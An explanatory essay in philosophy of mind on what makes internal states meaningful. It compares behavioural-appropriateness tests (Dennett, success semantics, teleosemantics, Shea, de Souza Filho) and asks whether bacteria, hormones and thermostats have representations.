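# How strictly behaviour must fit its target before a system's internal states count as meaningful

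## What is being asked when we ask whether an internal state is meaningful?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief that London is an English city, a wish for rain and a fear of spiders all have it, but a puddle does not. The word is misleading in English because it has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention is just one kind of state that has it, alongside beliefs, hopes and perceptions. The root is the Latin *tendere*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the image behind it is of the mind as a bow with arrows to aim at different targets.

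Franz Brentano brought intentionality, the property of being about something, into modern philosophy in 1874. He noticed that a mental state can be directed at something that doesn't exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar. Brentano concluded that only minds have intentionality and that nothing physical does. Many later philosophers have tried to show that physical states can have it, by explaining it in terms of things that are not themselves about anything, such as causes, correlations and evolutionary history. They must decide which physical states qualify, and very simple creatures are the hard cases.

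### A robin and a twig

In an invented example, a robin is hunting on a lawn. Something thin and brown twitches in the grass, and the robin hops across, pecks, and gets a worm. A few minutes later the wind moves a twig of about the same size. The robin hops across and pecks in just the same way, but gets only the twig.

Between the light reaching the bird's eye and the beak coming down, its brain was in some internal state. An internal state is a condition inside a system, such as a pattern of nerve activity or, in a machine, a pattern of activation in a network, whether or not it is about anything. Suppose the same state occurred both times. We can ask four questions about it, which are easy to confuse.

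One question is whether the state is about anything at all. It might be only a link in the causal chain from a moving brown thing to a peck, and no more about worms than a falling domino is about the domino before it. A state that does have content, and can therefore be correct or incorrect, is a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the question of representational status and separates it from the question of why a representation has one content rather than another. Philosophers have tended to work on the second question.

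The target is whatever a state or a piece of behaviour is directed at on a given occasion. On the second occasion, the target was the twig, because the bird was looking at it and pecked it. The target can therefore change from one minute to the next while the state stays the same.

One question is how the state represents its target as being. The answer is the state's content, which philosophers, above all Robert Cummins, distinguish from its target. The content might be that there is a worm there, that there is food there, or only that something thin is moving. Philosophers often call content what a state "says", which is a harmless metaphor as long as it isn't taken to mean that there is a sentence in the robin's head.

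Whether an internal state is wrong depends on both its target and its content. Suppose a robin pecks at a moving twig. If the content of its internal state is that there is a worm, the state misrepresents the twig. If the content is only that something thin is moving there, the state is correct, and the peck failed because thin moving things are not always edible. A wasted peck therefore does not by itself prove that anything in the robin's brain was mistaken. A state that is not about anything, such as a sunburn, cannot be wrong.

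Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, and a simple theory shows why it is hard to explain. Suppose that a state represents whatever always causes it. Joan sees a small fox at dusk and believes that there is a cat. On this theory, because a fox has caused a belief of this type, such beliefs must mean something like *cat or small fox* rather than *cat*, and Joan's belief is true. Likewise, the robin's state would mean *worm or twig*. Anything that causes a state becomes part of its content, so the state can never be wrong. A test of meaningfulness must therefore allow a state to be caused by something other than what it represents.

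Meaning in this sense is separate from consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) gives the example of someone in dreamless sleep who senses and adjusts the position of their limbs, presumably without any experience of doing so. Some philosophers, including Karen Neander and David Papineau, also allow that a being could have experiences even though its states are not about anything.

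### The idea under test

One popular answer to the question of status is that a state is meaningful because it leads to behaviour appropriate to its target. On this view, the robin's state is about worms because it makes the robin respond appropriately to worms, at least from a robin's point of view. Behavioural appropriateness is this fit between a system's behaviour and its target, judged by some standard.

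Pecking is not appropriate to a twig, so a bird that pecks at one has made a mistake. If a state had meaning only on the occasions when it produced appropriate behaviour, it would lose its meaning whenever the bird made such a mistake, and misrepresentation would be impossible. The idea therefore has to concern kinds of state and what they do over many occasions.

The philosopher Sérgio Farias de Souza Filho gives a careful version of this idea in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*. He looks for a "success pattern", in which a state prompts behaviour in pursuit of a result, and the behaviour achieves that result under some condition in the outside world. The state is true if the condition holds and false if it doesn't, and the behaviour succeeds or fails accordingly. The twig poses no problem for this account because it is a case where the condition was missing. He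 also requires the organism to use the state as a proxy for the outside condition. This excludes things such as an eagle's wing, which can succeed or fail at soaring but isn't about anything, because the eagle doesn't use the state of its wing as a stand-in for anything else.

Many simple things still meet both requirements, and de Souza Filho himself thinks the requirements let in too much. He calls this the problem of demarcation, the problem of finding the minimal conditions a state must satisfy to represent a thing, when many systems merely register it and react. It is not in dispute that beliefs represent and that rocks and tables don't. The harder cases in between include the way single-celled paramecia avoid light, the honeybee's dance, and the activity of cells in the human retina.

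Philosophers' intuitions about these cases vary too much to settle them. De Souza Filho prefers to ask whether calling a state a representation explains anything that a plainer description would leave unexplained. Most of the disputants accept some version of that criterion, and they also agree that a representation must be capable of being accurate or inaccurate. For this reason Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, denies that the dispute is only about a word. They disagree about what the criterion implies. Artiga defends a liberal test, which counts many simple systems as having meaningful states, and in a later paper he extends it to plants and bacteria, including the Venus flytrap. A strict test adds conditions that exclude such systems. Peter Schulte, a critic of the liberal view, replied in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019) that Artiga had answered the wrong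 argument and that the real explanatory challenge remained unanswered.

### Five ways to make the test stricter

"Strict" can mean several things here, and people who call a test too lax do not always have the same laxity in mind.

Whether behaviour is appropriate depends on the standard used to judge it. Pecking at worms is appropriate if the standard is getting food, but it may not be if the standard is getting the most food for the least effort, or keeping out of sight of a cat. We also have to say where the standard comes from. It could be the animal's present goal, an observer's interests, or a biological function in the historical sense, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because ancestral glands that did so helped their owners survive and reproduce. A test that accepts any benefit as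 the standard is easier to pass than one that requires a history of selection.

Strictness also depends on the range of circumstances in which the behaviour has to stay appropriate. Artiga takes up an argument by the philosopher Kim Sterelny that compares two animals. Argentine ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile in response to a chemical cue. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, the workers carried 90 per cent of them to the pile. Piping plovers, which are shorebirds, put on a distracting display when a predator comes near the nest, and they adjust it to the intruder's distance, line of approach and level of threat. If the circumstances were slightly different, the plover would still respond to danger, whereas the ant would still respond to the chemical, whether or not there was a corpse. Sterelny concludes that the plover has a representation and the ant does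 not. Artiga points out that one could instead conclude that both have representations, and that the ant's is about the chemical. Breadth of response might then determine what a state is about without determining whether it is meaningful.

Tests can also differ in how precisely behaviour must pick out the target. The robin's pecking fits worms, but it fits food equally well, and on a lawn where most thin moving things are worms, it also fits thin moving things. Under a lenient test, the state counts as meaningful if the behaviour fits any of these descriptions. A stricter test also requires that something about the bird favour one description over the others, though there may be nothing that does.

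The requirement that a system be capable of error can also be made stricter. Almost anything that responds to a cue can misfire, so if misfiring is enough, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Artiga makes this point about the stickleback, a fish whose males attack red-bellied rivals. The brain state behind the attack can occur when no red belly is present, so it meets the requirement. Stricter tests ask for a particular kind of error, such as one in which the creature has the right target but represents it wrongly, or one that the creature itself could discover. A robin that drops the twig and pecks there again a second later would meet the loosest requirement, but probably not the requirement that it could discover its own error.

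Finally, a test can set conditions on what happens inside the system as well as on its behaviour. De Souza Filho adds such a condition to the success pattern. He requires a constancy mechanism, a process that keeps a sensory state the same while an outside feature stays the same, even though the stimulation reaching the senses varies. For example, a grey coffee cup looks uniformly grey even when half of it is in shadow and sends much less light to the eye. This demand overlaps with the one about range, since a creature with such a mechanism will usually cope with varied circumstances, but it concerns how the creature does this rather than what it does.

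A theorist can be strict about one of these and lenient about another. De Souza Filho insists on constancy but takes no position on what determines the result an organism pursues, and he accepts a creature that only ever responds in one way. Two strict tests can therefore give different results for the same animal.

### What it costs to set the bar in the wrong place

If the standard is too lenient, it counts states as meaningful that hardly anyone wants to include. Sterelny's example is saliva. The salivary glands produce it, the digestive system uses it, and it prepares that system for food, so by a simple functional test it represents food. In a similar example from Schulte, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases antidiuretic hormone when the blood becomes too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. A thermostat seems to qualify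 at least as well as either. The philosopher William Ramsey gives the most extreme case, in an argument that *Representation Re-construed* (2018) discusses. If a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, then the firing pin of a gun represents whether someone has pulled the trigger. Adding a requirement of appropriate behaviour does not obviously exclude the firing pin, because striking the cartridge is the appropriate response to a pulled trigger.

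The main loss in such cases is explanatory. A biologist who claims that a toad snaps because it represents prey means to explain the snap. If firing pins also represent things, the biologist has claimed little more than that one event led to another.

Artiga accepts that the hormone is a representation, and he has a fair case, since physiologists already describe hormones as chemical messengers and compare them to signals in the nervous system. To exclude saliva, he suggests requiring the link between a representation and its effect to be arbitrary. Many different brain states could have connected red bellies to aggression in the stickleback, while the connection between saliva and digestion is much tighter. This condition would exclude saliva if someone could define "arbitrary" precisely enough, which Artiga leaves to future work.

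A test for meaning can also be too strict, denying meaning to states that nearly everyone considers meaningful and ruling out some working science. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for at least three kinds of predator (leopards, martial eagles and pythons). An eagle call makes monkeys on the ground look up or run into dense bush, and makes monkeys in the trees look up or run out of them. The researchers who described this concluded that each call represented a different class of danger. A test that required language, or beliefs about one's own beliefs, would rule out that conclusion. Some animal cases are less secure. De Souza Filho counts the honeybee's dance as a representation of where the nectar is, but the philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks the dance could be described just as well in terms of reliable correlation and biological function.

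David Rakison and Jaime Derringer reported in 2008 that five-month-old infants respond differently to pictures with the features of a spider, such as curved legs and an elongated body, and suggested that humans have an innate perceptual representation of spiders. Artiga uses this against anyone who disqualifies the ants for relying on a single cue. The ants could have used another cue only if they had evolved differently, and the same seems true of an infant's built-in response to spider shapes. Disqualifying the ants for that reason would therefore disqualify the infants too, which is harder to accept.

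The argument is good against a test that simply counts cues, but weaker against one that requires constancy, because the visual system has to recover a shape from images that change with distance and angle. It is unclear from Artiga's description of the experiments whether infants respond to the spider shape across such changes. If they do, they would pass a constancy test, while the ants, with their one chemical cue, would still fail it.

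## What makes behaviour appropriate to its target?

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans took perceptual experience to present the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false before the subject makes any judgement. In a passage Hutto quotes in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Evans says that an internal state must have "appropriate connections with behaviour" to count as meaningful, which he explains as a certain motive force on what the subject does. A pattern of activity in the robin's brain that matched the positions of the worms perfectly but never affected where the robin hopped would fail this condition.

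Gilbert Harman makes a similar point about concepts in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), referring to Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). On his account, someone who has the concept of food can, in certain circumstances, recognise food, and this allows them to treat it appropriately by eating it. The qualification about circumstances matters because an animal that has just eaten can recognise food and leave it alone.

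Language loosens the requirement. A person who cannot tell an oak from an elm can still wonder whether there are oaks in the garden, because they use the word "oak" and other people can tell the trees apart. Their behaviour towards trees need not be appropriate to oaks in particular. A robin has no experts to rely on, so what its internal states mean depends more on its own behaviour.

An animal may also bite something that only looks like food. Harman calls this misfunctioning, which he can do because he defines the concept's function in terms of real food. He adds that functions are relative to a normal context, and he admits that the choice of context is sometimes arbitrary. He compares functions with solubility. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends partly on the water's temperature, pressure and purity, so anyone who calls it soluble has in mind some normal way of mixing it.

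Barbara von Eckardt built a requirement of this kind into her definition of representation. Following Charles Sanders Peirce, she treated representation as a three-part relation between a vehicle (the physical item that does the representing), an object and an interpretation. *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie, 2004) takes up her account. When a driver reads a road sign, the interpretation is the sign's effect on the driver. A state in the brain has no reader, so its interpretation has to be an effect within the same creature. This effect changes what the creature is disposed to do and so brings the creature into an appropriate relation to the object. The vehicle must also have its own link to the object, and O'Brien and Opie favour a kind of resemblance. It helps to treat this link as separate from the effect on behaviour, because if a state's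 content consisted entirely in the behaviour it produces, the content could hardly cause that behaviour.

None of these statements settles what "appropriate" means. Harman speaks of acting in the light of one's needs and other ends, but these can conflict. A hungry robin may want to stay for one more worm when it needs to escape an approaching cat. The explanation would also be circular if appropriate behaviour towards a worm just meant whatever a bird would do if it correctly represented the worm, since appropriateness is supposed to explain representation. A useful standard must specify when behaviour is inappropriate, ideally without mentioning beliefs, desires or anything else that already has content.

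### The most reasonable move

One standard is rationality, as judged by someone trying to make sense of the system. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduces it with a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle but would take far too much calculation. The player could instead work from the program, assuming that every part works as designed, which is the design stance. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

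When someone plays a game against a computer, their best hope is to assume that it will make the most rational move, given its goals, the rules and the information it has. This is the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. On this standard, behaviour is appropriate when it is the most reasonable thing to do given the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes.

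Suppose a chess computer gives away its queen. It may have had false information, perhaps about how many moves ahead its opponent can see. In that case its belief was wrong, but the move was still appropriate to that belief. If its information was good and it moved badly anyway, it failed to act rationally. The interpreter may also have misjudged its goals, for example because someone had set the program to let beginners win.

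It is hard to tell from outside whether surprising behaviour comes from irrationality or from beliefs and desires we didn't expect. Dennett observes that when a person surprises us, we first suppose that they didn't hear, don't know English, or want something other than we thought, and we doubt their rationality only later. An interpreter who revises enough of the beliefs and desires they attribute to someone can make almost any behaviour look reasonable. Dennett accepts that some people are so unpredictable that we stop interpreting them this way, but he doesn't say exactly when we should stop.

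This standard openly assumes content. To have information in the relevant sense, a system must do more than store it. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses its information only in a sense too weak to guide a chess move. Dennett says that possessing information or misinformation is just as intentional a notion as belief, and that we have to specify a computer's goals in the same way as desires.

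Dennett imagines a planet whose inhabitants are nothing like us. If natural selection has been at work there, they will respond to common events in ways that are normally appropriate, meaning that the responses help the species to propagate. A visitor could work out what is dangerous and what is beneficial to such creatures, then ascribe to them beliefs appropriate to what they sense, desires appropriate to their needs, and actions appropriate to both. Each ascription depends on the others, and Dennett says that this circularity is no accident. The ascriptions rest only on the needs of survival, the regularities in what the creatures do, and the assumption that selection has designed them well.

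The circularity does no harm when the aim is prediction. Dennett claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to intentional systems works, not that the systems really have them, and he regards the decision to ascribe them as a practical one. This won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether a state in the robin's brain is about worms. But the needs and the history of selection would exist whether or not anyone visited the planet, so they are a more promising source of a standard.

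### Getting what one wants

Another standard is the satisfaction of desire. The British philosopher F. P. Ramsey suggested it in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990 under the name success semantics. On this view, a belief is true in exactly those conditions in which acting on it would satisfy the accompanying desire. Those conditions are also the belief's content, since a belief's content is what has to be so for the belief to be true.

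Ramsey's example was a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. He thought we could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that its behaviour is useful if and only if they are.

The example depends on what the chicken wants. Suppose it wants only not to be ill. Leaving the caterpillar alone would satisfy that desire whether the caterpillar was poisonous or harmless, so the formula would make the belief true whatever the caterpillar was like. To get the right answer, we have to suppose that the chicken is hungry and wants to eat whatever it safely can. Leaving a harmless caterpillar alone then means missing a meal, so the refusal serves the chicken's desires only when the caterpillar is poisonous.

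On this standard, behaviour fails when the agent acts on a belief and doesn't get what it wanted. This causes trouble with people, who act on many beliefs at once. Suppose a woman wants a coffee and believes that the café on the corner is open and that her wallet is in her bag. The café is open, but her wallet is at home, so she gets no coffee. Acting on her belief about the café would have satisfied her desire only if the café had been open *and* she had had her wallet. By the formula, her belief about the café is therefore true only if both conditions hold, so here it is false. That is plainly wrong, since the café was open. Her belief about the wallet gets the same truth condition, as does every other belief that guided her to the café.

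The obvious repair would make the formula circular. It would require that acting on a belief satisfy the desire provided that the agent's other beliefs are true, but the formula was supposed to explain what it is for a belief to be true.

A better account starts with whole sets of beliefs. All the beliefs in a set are true when acting on them together would succeed, and we find out what one belief contributes by comparing the sets in which it occurs. The woman's belief about the café might also lead her there to shelter from the rain, or to meet a friend who has promised to pay. On those occasions she still needs the café to be open, but she doesn't need her wallet. This avoids the circle, but only for a creature with enough beliefs and desires to make such comparisons possible. A chicken with a single aversion has too few, though it also has fewer other beliefs that could be false.

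Comparing sets does not remove conditions that every set shares. For example, none of the woman's trips would succeed if the pavement collapsed under her, yet she has no belief about the pavement. A defender of the formula therefore needs some way to treat solid pavements as part of a normal background, which brings back Harman's question of which background is normal.

The formula also takes the content of desires for granted, because we can't tell whether an action would satisfy a desire without knowing what the desire is for. Bertrand Russell held, roughly, that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, it would follow that he had wanted the punch. Success semantics therefore needs an account of the content of desires before it can explain the content of beliefs.

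### The effect that selection favoured

Teleosemantics, whose best-known defenders are the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, uses biological function to fill this gap. In de Souza Filho's simple version of its minimal condition, a sensory state represents something if the behaviour it triggers has a biological function and the system that produces the behaviour uses the state as a proxy for some outside condition. The organism is trying to achieve whatever natural selection favoured the behaviour for achieving. An animal's flight from a predator aims at escape because escaping kept its ancestors alive, whether or not the animal has a desire to escape.

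Millikan emphasises the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Hutto explains her view with the honeybee's dance. A forager returns to the hive and dances, and the watching bees, the consumers, fly to the nectar. Features of the dance map onto the nectar's location by a rule that could be written mathematically. The function of the watching bees' response is to get them to nectar, and they can achieve this in the way their ancestors did only if there is nectar where the rule leads. The consumers' needs therefore determine what the dance has to match.

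A bee's dance can have a specific function even if no bee has danced in exactly that way before. Hutto compares this to a photocopier, which has the general function of copying whatever is on the glass, and so has the function of copying a particular page when somebody puts it there.

For Millikan, it doesn't matter how often a state corresponds to the thing it is supposed to match, so her theory differs sharply from one on which a state represents whatever usually causes it. She often uses the example of sperm, whose tails are for reaching an ovum even though very few sperm ever do. The successes, however rare, have to explain why the trait has survived. If most of the thin moving things on a lawn were twigs, the robin's state could still have the function of matching worms, and the bird would be wrong most of the time.

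If the dance points to a bare field, it has misrepresented where the nectar is. But if it points to the right field and a storm kills the bees on the way, they have failed without any misrepresentation. Millikan's mapping rule helps separate these cases. Good weather and the presence of nectar may both be normal conditions for a successful flight, meaning that they help explain how such flights succeeded in the past, but only the location of the nectar changes with the form of the dance. Success semantics had no comparable way to exclude the collapsing pavement.

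The standard's great advantage over the other two is that it does not assume content, because natural selection needs no beliefs or desires to operate. Its drawback is that a creature with no evolutionary history would have no meaningful states, however well its behaviour fit its target. Hutto also doubts that the standard achieves as much as some of its supporters think. He accepts that selection supplies a kind of correctness, so that a bee's dance can be right or wrong, but he denies that this correctness amounts to truth.

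Learning poses another difficulty. Millikan derives the function of learned behaviour from the function of the learning mechanism. This works well in some cases. Human infants prefer to look at faces, and if their learning mechanism evolved to track people by their faces, then an infant who learns to recognise a new person has a state with the function of tracking that person. In classical conditioning, however, an animal can learn to associate almost anything with anything. We can say only that the mechanism's function is to track something useful, so it is very unclear what any particular association is supposed to match.

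### Robust and stable outcomes

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) still appeals to history but lets recent learning count in its own right. He adds a requirement about what the system can do now. His account concerns information processing below the level of conscious belief and desire, and his main example is how people reach for things.

If an experimenter moves a target while people are reaching for it and their eyes are jumping from one point to another, their hands still arrive at the target, even though they don't notice the change. When people wear prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they at first miss by nearly that much. After a number of attempts they hit the target again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, can still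 correct a reach while making it, but they do not adapt to the goggles. A healthy person evidently has two processes that keep the hand on target, one that corrects each movement and one that adjusts those corrections with practice.

Shea calls touching the target a robust outcome. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. He is fairly strict about what counts as a different input. A detector built to respond at 20°C that also responds at 19.5°C still has only one kind of input, whereas a device that responds both to a temperature of 20°C and to an increase in light has two. He doesn't require the system to have several methods of producing the outcome. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions can qualify, because it uses various seasonal cues to time the scattering, and some seeds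 reach a sunny gap in the forest wherever the gap is. A ball that shakes constantly until it reaches the bottom of a crater does not qualify, because no input affects its shaking.

The outcome must also have a history that helps to explain why the system produces it. For Shea, an outcome is stabilised if it has contributed systematically in at least one of these ways:

- directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it
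- through learning, to this system's disposition to produce it
- directly to the survival of the system, if the system is an organism

Shea gives a list because a general formula would count too many effects as functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that an effect is a thing's function if the thing is there because it has that effect. By that formula, a leaking gas hose would have the function of leaking if the gas poisoned everyone who came near enough to mend it. The word "directly" excludes further effects. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help keep it alive, but only getting the grape does so directly.

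A task function is an outcome that is robust and that is also either stabilised or the result of deliberate design. Shea illustrates the idea with a small machine that travels along a line and stops at a place *T*. One of its internal registers, *r*, varies with its position, while another, *t*, is fixed at the value for *T*. The machine subtracts one from the other,

δ = *t* − *r*,

and uses the difference to set the speed and direction of its wheels. When δ reaches zero, it stops.

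Suppose that *T* is at 10 and the machine is at 4. Then δ is 6, and the machine moves forward until it reaches *T*. If someone pushes it back to 2, δ becomes 8 and it sets off again. Now suppose there is a charging point at *T*, and electrical noise makes *r* read 10 when the machine is only at 7. The machine stops at 7 and its battery runs down. According to Shea, we can explain this failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the machine's position, just as we explain its successful trips by saying that *r* represented its position correctly.

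This explanation depends on the machine's history. If a random event changed *t*, the machine would head just as reliably for some other place, and nothing about its present workings would show whether it was now making a mistake or pursuing a new goal. Shea answers that going elsewhere is a failure once reaching *T* has helped explain why the machine still exists and is still disposed to go there.

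A machine with a battery is not an organism, so by Shea's own definition its survival alone doesn't give it a task function. But he also describes a version in which *t* keeps changing at random until the machine happens to find the charging point, and then stays fixed. This simple form of learning does satisfy the definition.

On this standard, learning is enough to make behaviour appropriate, so appropriate behaviour can still be bad for the animal. A rat that has learned to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its reward centres succeeds every time it presses, although this does nothing for its survival or reproduction. In some spiders, reproduction conflicts with survival, because males mate even though the female will then eat them. Shea accepts that one animal can have task functions that conflict, and thinks that representation explains most when selection, learning and survival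 all favour the same outcome. On his view, the robin that stays on the lawn with the cat nearby may be behaving appropriately for one function and inappropriately for another.

Shea gives two reasons for judging present behaviour by its past benefits rather than by the good it is likely to do. Almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, so if functions depended on possible benefits, there would be far too many of them. Past benefits can also explain why an animal is behaving in a certain way now, whereas future ones can't.

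Shea can explain how selection and survival give a system task functions without assuming content. Learning looks more doubtful, since people learn from rewards such as money and smiles, which seem to need interpreting. Shea replies that we can explain why a child claps by pointing out that clapping made a parent smile in the past, without supposing that the child represents the smile as a reward. Deliberate design does assume content. An engineer could build a robot that finds its way to a power source from any direction and uses the energy to blow itself up. Finding the power source would be its task function only because the engineer intended it. Shea grants that design therefore cannot be the ultimate source of meaning, and he sets it aside when he explains content that does not derive from anyone else's.

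### The success pattern condition

These standards disagree about what makes a result the right one, but most of them fit the success pattern described earlier: a state *S* prompts behaviour *B* in pursuit of a result *R*, which *B* achieves when an external condition *C* obtains. The exact condition, as de Souza Filho states it, is that a sensory state represents an external feature provided that:

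1. there is a success pattern in the system's behavioural output, and
2. the system uses the state as a proxy for the presence of that feature in producing the behaviour.

In de Souza Filho's own example, *S* is a state in an animal's brain, *B* is running away, *R* is escape from a predator, and *C* is the presence of a predator. Success also requires the animal to run away in a suitable manner, since it can be right that a predator is present and still run straight into it. If there is no predator, he counts the flight as a failure, although the animal comes to no harm. This makes sense only if *R* is escape from an actual predator and not merely staying uneaten. Ramsey's chicken raised the same difficulty, because the content of its belief depended on exactly what it wanted.

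De Souza Filho deliberately leaves open what determines *R* in the condition. A supporter of success semantics can say that the satisfaction of a desire determines it, and Millikan or Papineau can say that a biological function does. Shea can say that a task function does, though he would also require the system to achieve the result robustly.

Dennett's intentional systems fit less well. The chess player predicts the computer's moves without finding an internal state that stands in for the queen, so the prediction doesn't show that the computer meets the second requirement. De Souza Filho also holds that a success pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it. He takes this idea of a real pattern from a later paper by Dennett (1991), but it depends less on what the interpreter finds convenient than the chess example does.

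De Souza Filho thinks that calling *S* a representation lets us explain why behaviour succeeds. We could describe every step from the light entering the animal's eye to the movement of its legs, and the description would still be true if everything outside the animal except the light were different. But we could not tell from it whether running away had achieved anything, because for that we have to relate the state to the predator and the behaviour to escape.

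As he words it, the condition is sufficient for a state to be a representation, but he later treats it as only one of two necessary conditions. The other is the constancy mechanism.

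## Do bacteria and thermostats pass, and should they?

A system doesn't need a brain to meet the success pattern condition. It meets the condition by using an internal state as a proxy for something outside itself and acting on that state in pursuit of a result. A single cell, a gland or a switch on a wall may do this. Some philosophers accept that consequence, while others think it shows that the condition is too weak. The simple cases differ in ways that matter, though both groups tend to treat them as interchangeable.

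### Four simple systems

A paramecium is a single-celled organism that lives in water and swims away from light. De Souza Filho classes this as a tropism, a movement in a particular direction in response to an outside stimulus. The internal state is whatever change the light causes in the cell. The behaviour is swimming, the result is getting away from the light, and the outside condition is light on a certain side. Avoiding light helped ancestral paramecia survive, so on the teleosemantic view, which takes its standard from natural selection, that is what the behaviour is for. The cell also uses the state as a proxy, since its course depends on where the light is, and it therefore passes.

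It is less clear that the paramecium's state could ever be wrong. Following Sterelny, de Souza Filho holds that such a state occurs whenever its stimulus is present and never when it is absent. If so, the state can't represent light, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong and this state would be correct every time it occurred. A defender of the paramecium could reply that no real cell is so reliable, or that the state represents some danger that usually comes with light.

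Errors are much easier to imagine in magnetic bacteria, which contain chains of magnetic crystals. According to Kirschvink's *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*, the crystals passively line the cell up with the earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle that can tilt as well as turn. The bacteria normally live in the low-oxygen zone where mud meets water. If disturbed mud leaves them in oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them, the northern species swim rapidly towards magnetic north. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downward to the north, so this takes them back to the mud. The state is the alignment of the crystals, the behaviour is swimming the way they point, and the result is reaching water with little oxygen. The swimming succeeds if such water lies in that direction.

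In the Southern Hemisphere the field slopes downward to the south instead, and the bacteria there usually swim south. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske considered what would happen if someone moved one of these bacteria to the North Atlantic. It would keep swimming towards magnetic south, which would carry it up into the oxygen that kills it. Nothing inside the cell has broken. By the success pattern condition, the bacterium dies because its internal state misrepresents where the safe water is.

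The bacterium may not use its crystals as a proxy. Shea notes that dead magnetic bacteria still line up with a magnetic field. The field turns the crystals and the crystals turn the whole cell, so the alignment is just the direction the cell points, not a signal that a steering mechanism then acts on. In that respect it looks more like the eagle's wing, which de Souza Filho excludes, than like a state in an animal's brain. The usual account of what the crystals are for may also be incomplete, because in 2006 researchers reported bacteria in a Massachusetts salt pond that swim south.

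Antidiuretic hormone does better on this point because the hypothalamus releases it and a separate organ, the kidney, acts on it. The state is the presence of the hormone, the outside condition is that the blood is too concentrated, and the result is blood of the right concentration. If disease made the hypothalamus release the hormone when the blood was already dilute, the kidneys would dilute it further, which is a clear failure. Oddly, the "outside" condition is inside the body, and is outside only the organs that send and receive the signal.

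The thermostat example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The thermostat keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit by closing its switch when its own temperature falls to 66 and opening it at 70. We could say that it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch for that reason. Bennett prefers this to Ned Block's example of a vending machine that charges a dime for a Coke and, once someone has put in a nickel, needs only one more. Block compared the machine's state after the first nickel to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel, whereas the thermostat at least acts in a way that produces the temperature it "wants".

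In the success pattern, the thermostat's own temperature stands in for the room's. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermostat, it will heat a room that is already warm. The thermostat passes if a designer's purpose can supply the result, but de Souza Filho's condition does not settle whether it can.

### Does calling these states representations explain anything?

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that we can explain everything the magnetic bacterium does by its biological function of reaching oxygen-poor water, the conditions in which it normally lives, and its sensitivity to magnetic forces. Calling its alignment a representation as well, he says, "contributes nothing to explanation". Sterelny and Rescorla also object that theories that count such states as representations are too liberal.

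Burge's three ingredients can explain Dretske's case too. The bacterium's behaviour evolved where swimming south leads down, and someone has moved it to where swimming south leads up. These facts explain why it dies, without our having to add that it was mistaken about anything.

Shea makes a similar point about the gun's firing pin. A finger moves the trigger, the pin shoots forward, the charge ignites and the bullet flies off. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement and instructs the cartridge to fire only renames some of these events. Bennett says much the same of his thermostat. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this generalisation covers every case in which we could say that it wanted the room to be warmer. Bennett concludes that when one mechanical generalisation covers exactly the same cases as talk of wanting and thinking, we should prefer the mechanical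 one, and the other is false.

Ruth Millikan accepts that bacteria have representations but claims very little for them. In a passage that de Souza Filho quotes, she says that there is intentionality here "in the sort of way that zero is a number" and calls such states the humblest of limiting cases. Zero is a good comparison because it once seemed strange to count it as a number. Mathematicians accepted it because arithmetic works much better with it. Millikan's comparison would be more persuasive if counting bacterial states as representations similarly improved the theory of representation, for example by allowing one account to cover both bacteria and bees where we would otherwise need two.

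De Souza Filho replies that Burge's argument would defeat any attempt to explain representation in other terms. If a theory says that representation consists in a certain combination of function and sensitivity, anyone can substitute that combination for representation in an explanation and conclude that representation was never needed. By the same reasoning, gases would have no temperature, because we can explain everything temperature does by the motion of molecules. The reply shows that we can't reject a theory just because its explanations work without the word "representation". It has less force against Burge, who doesn't think that representation needs explaining in other terms.

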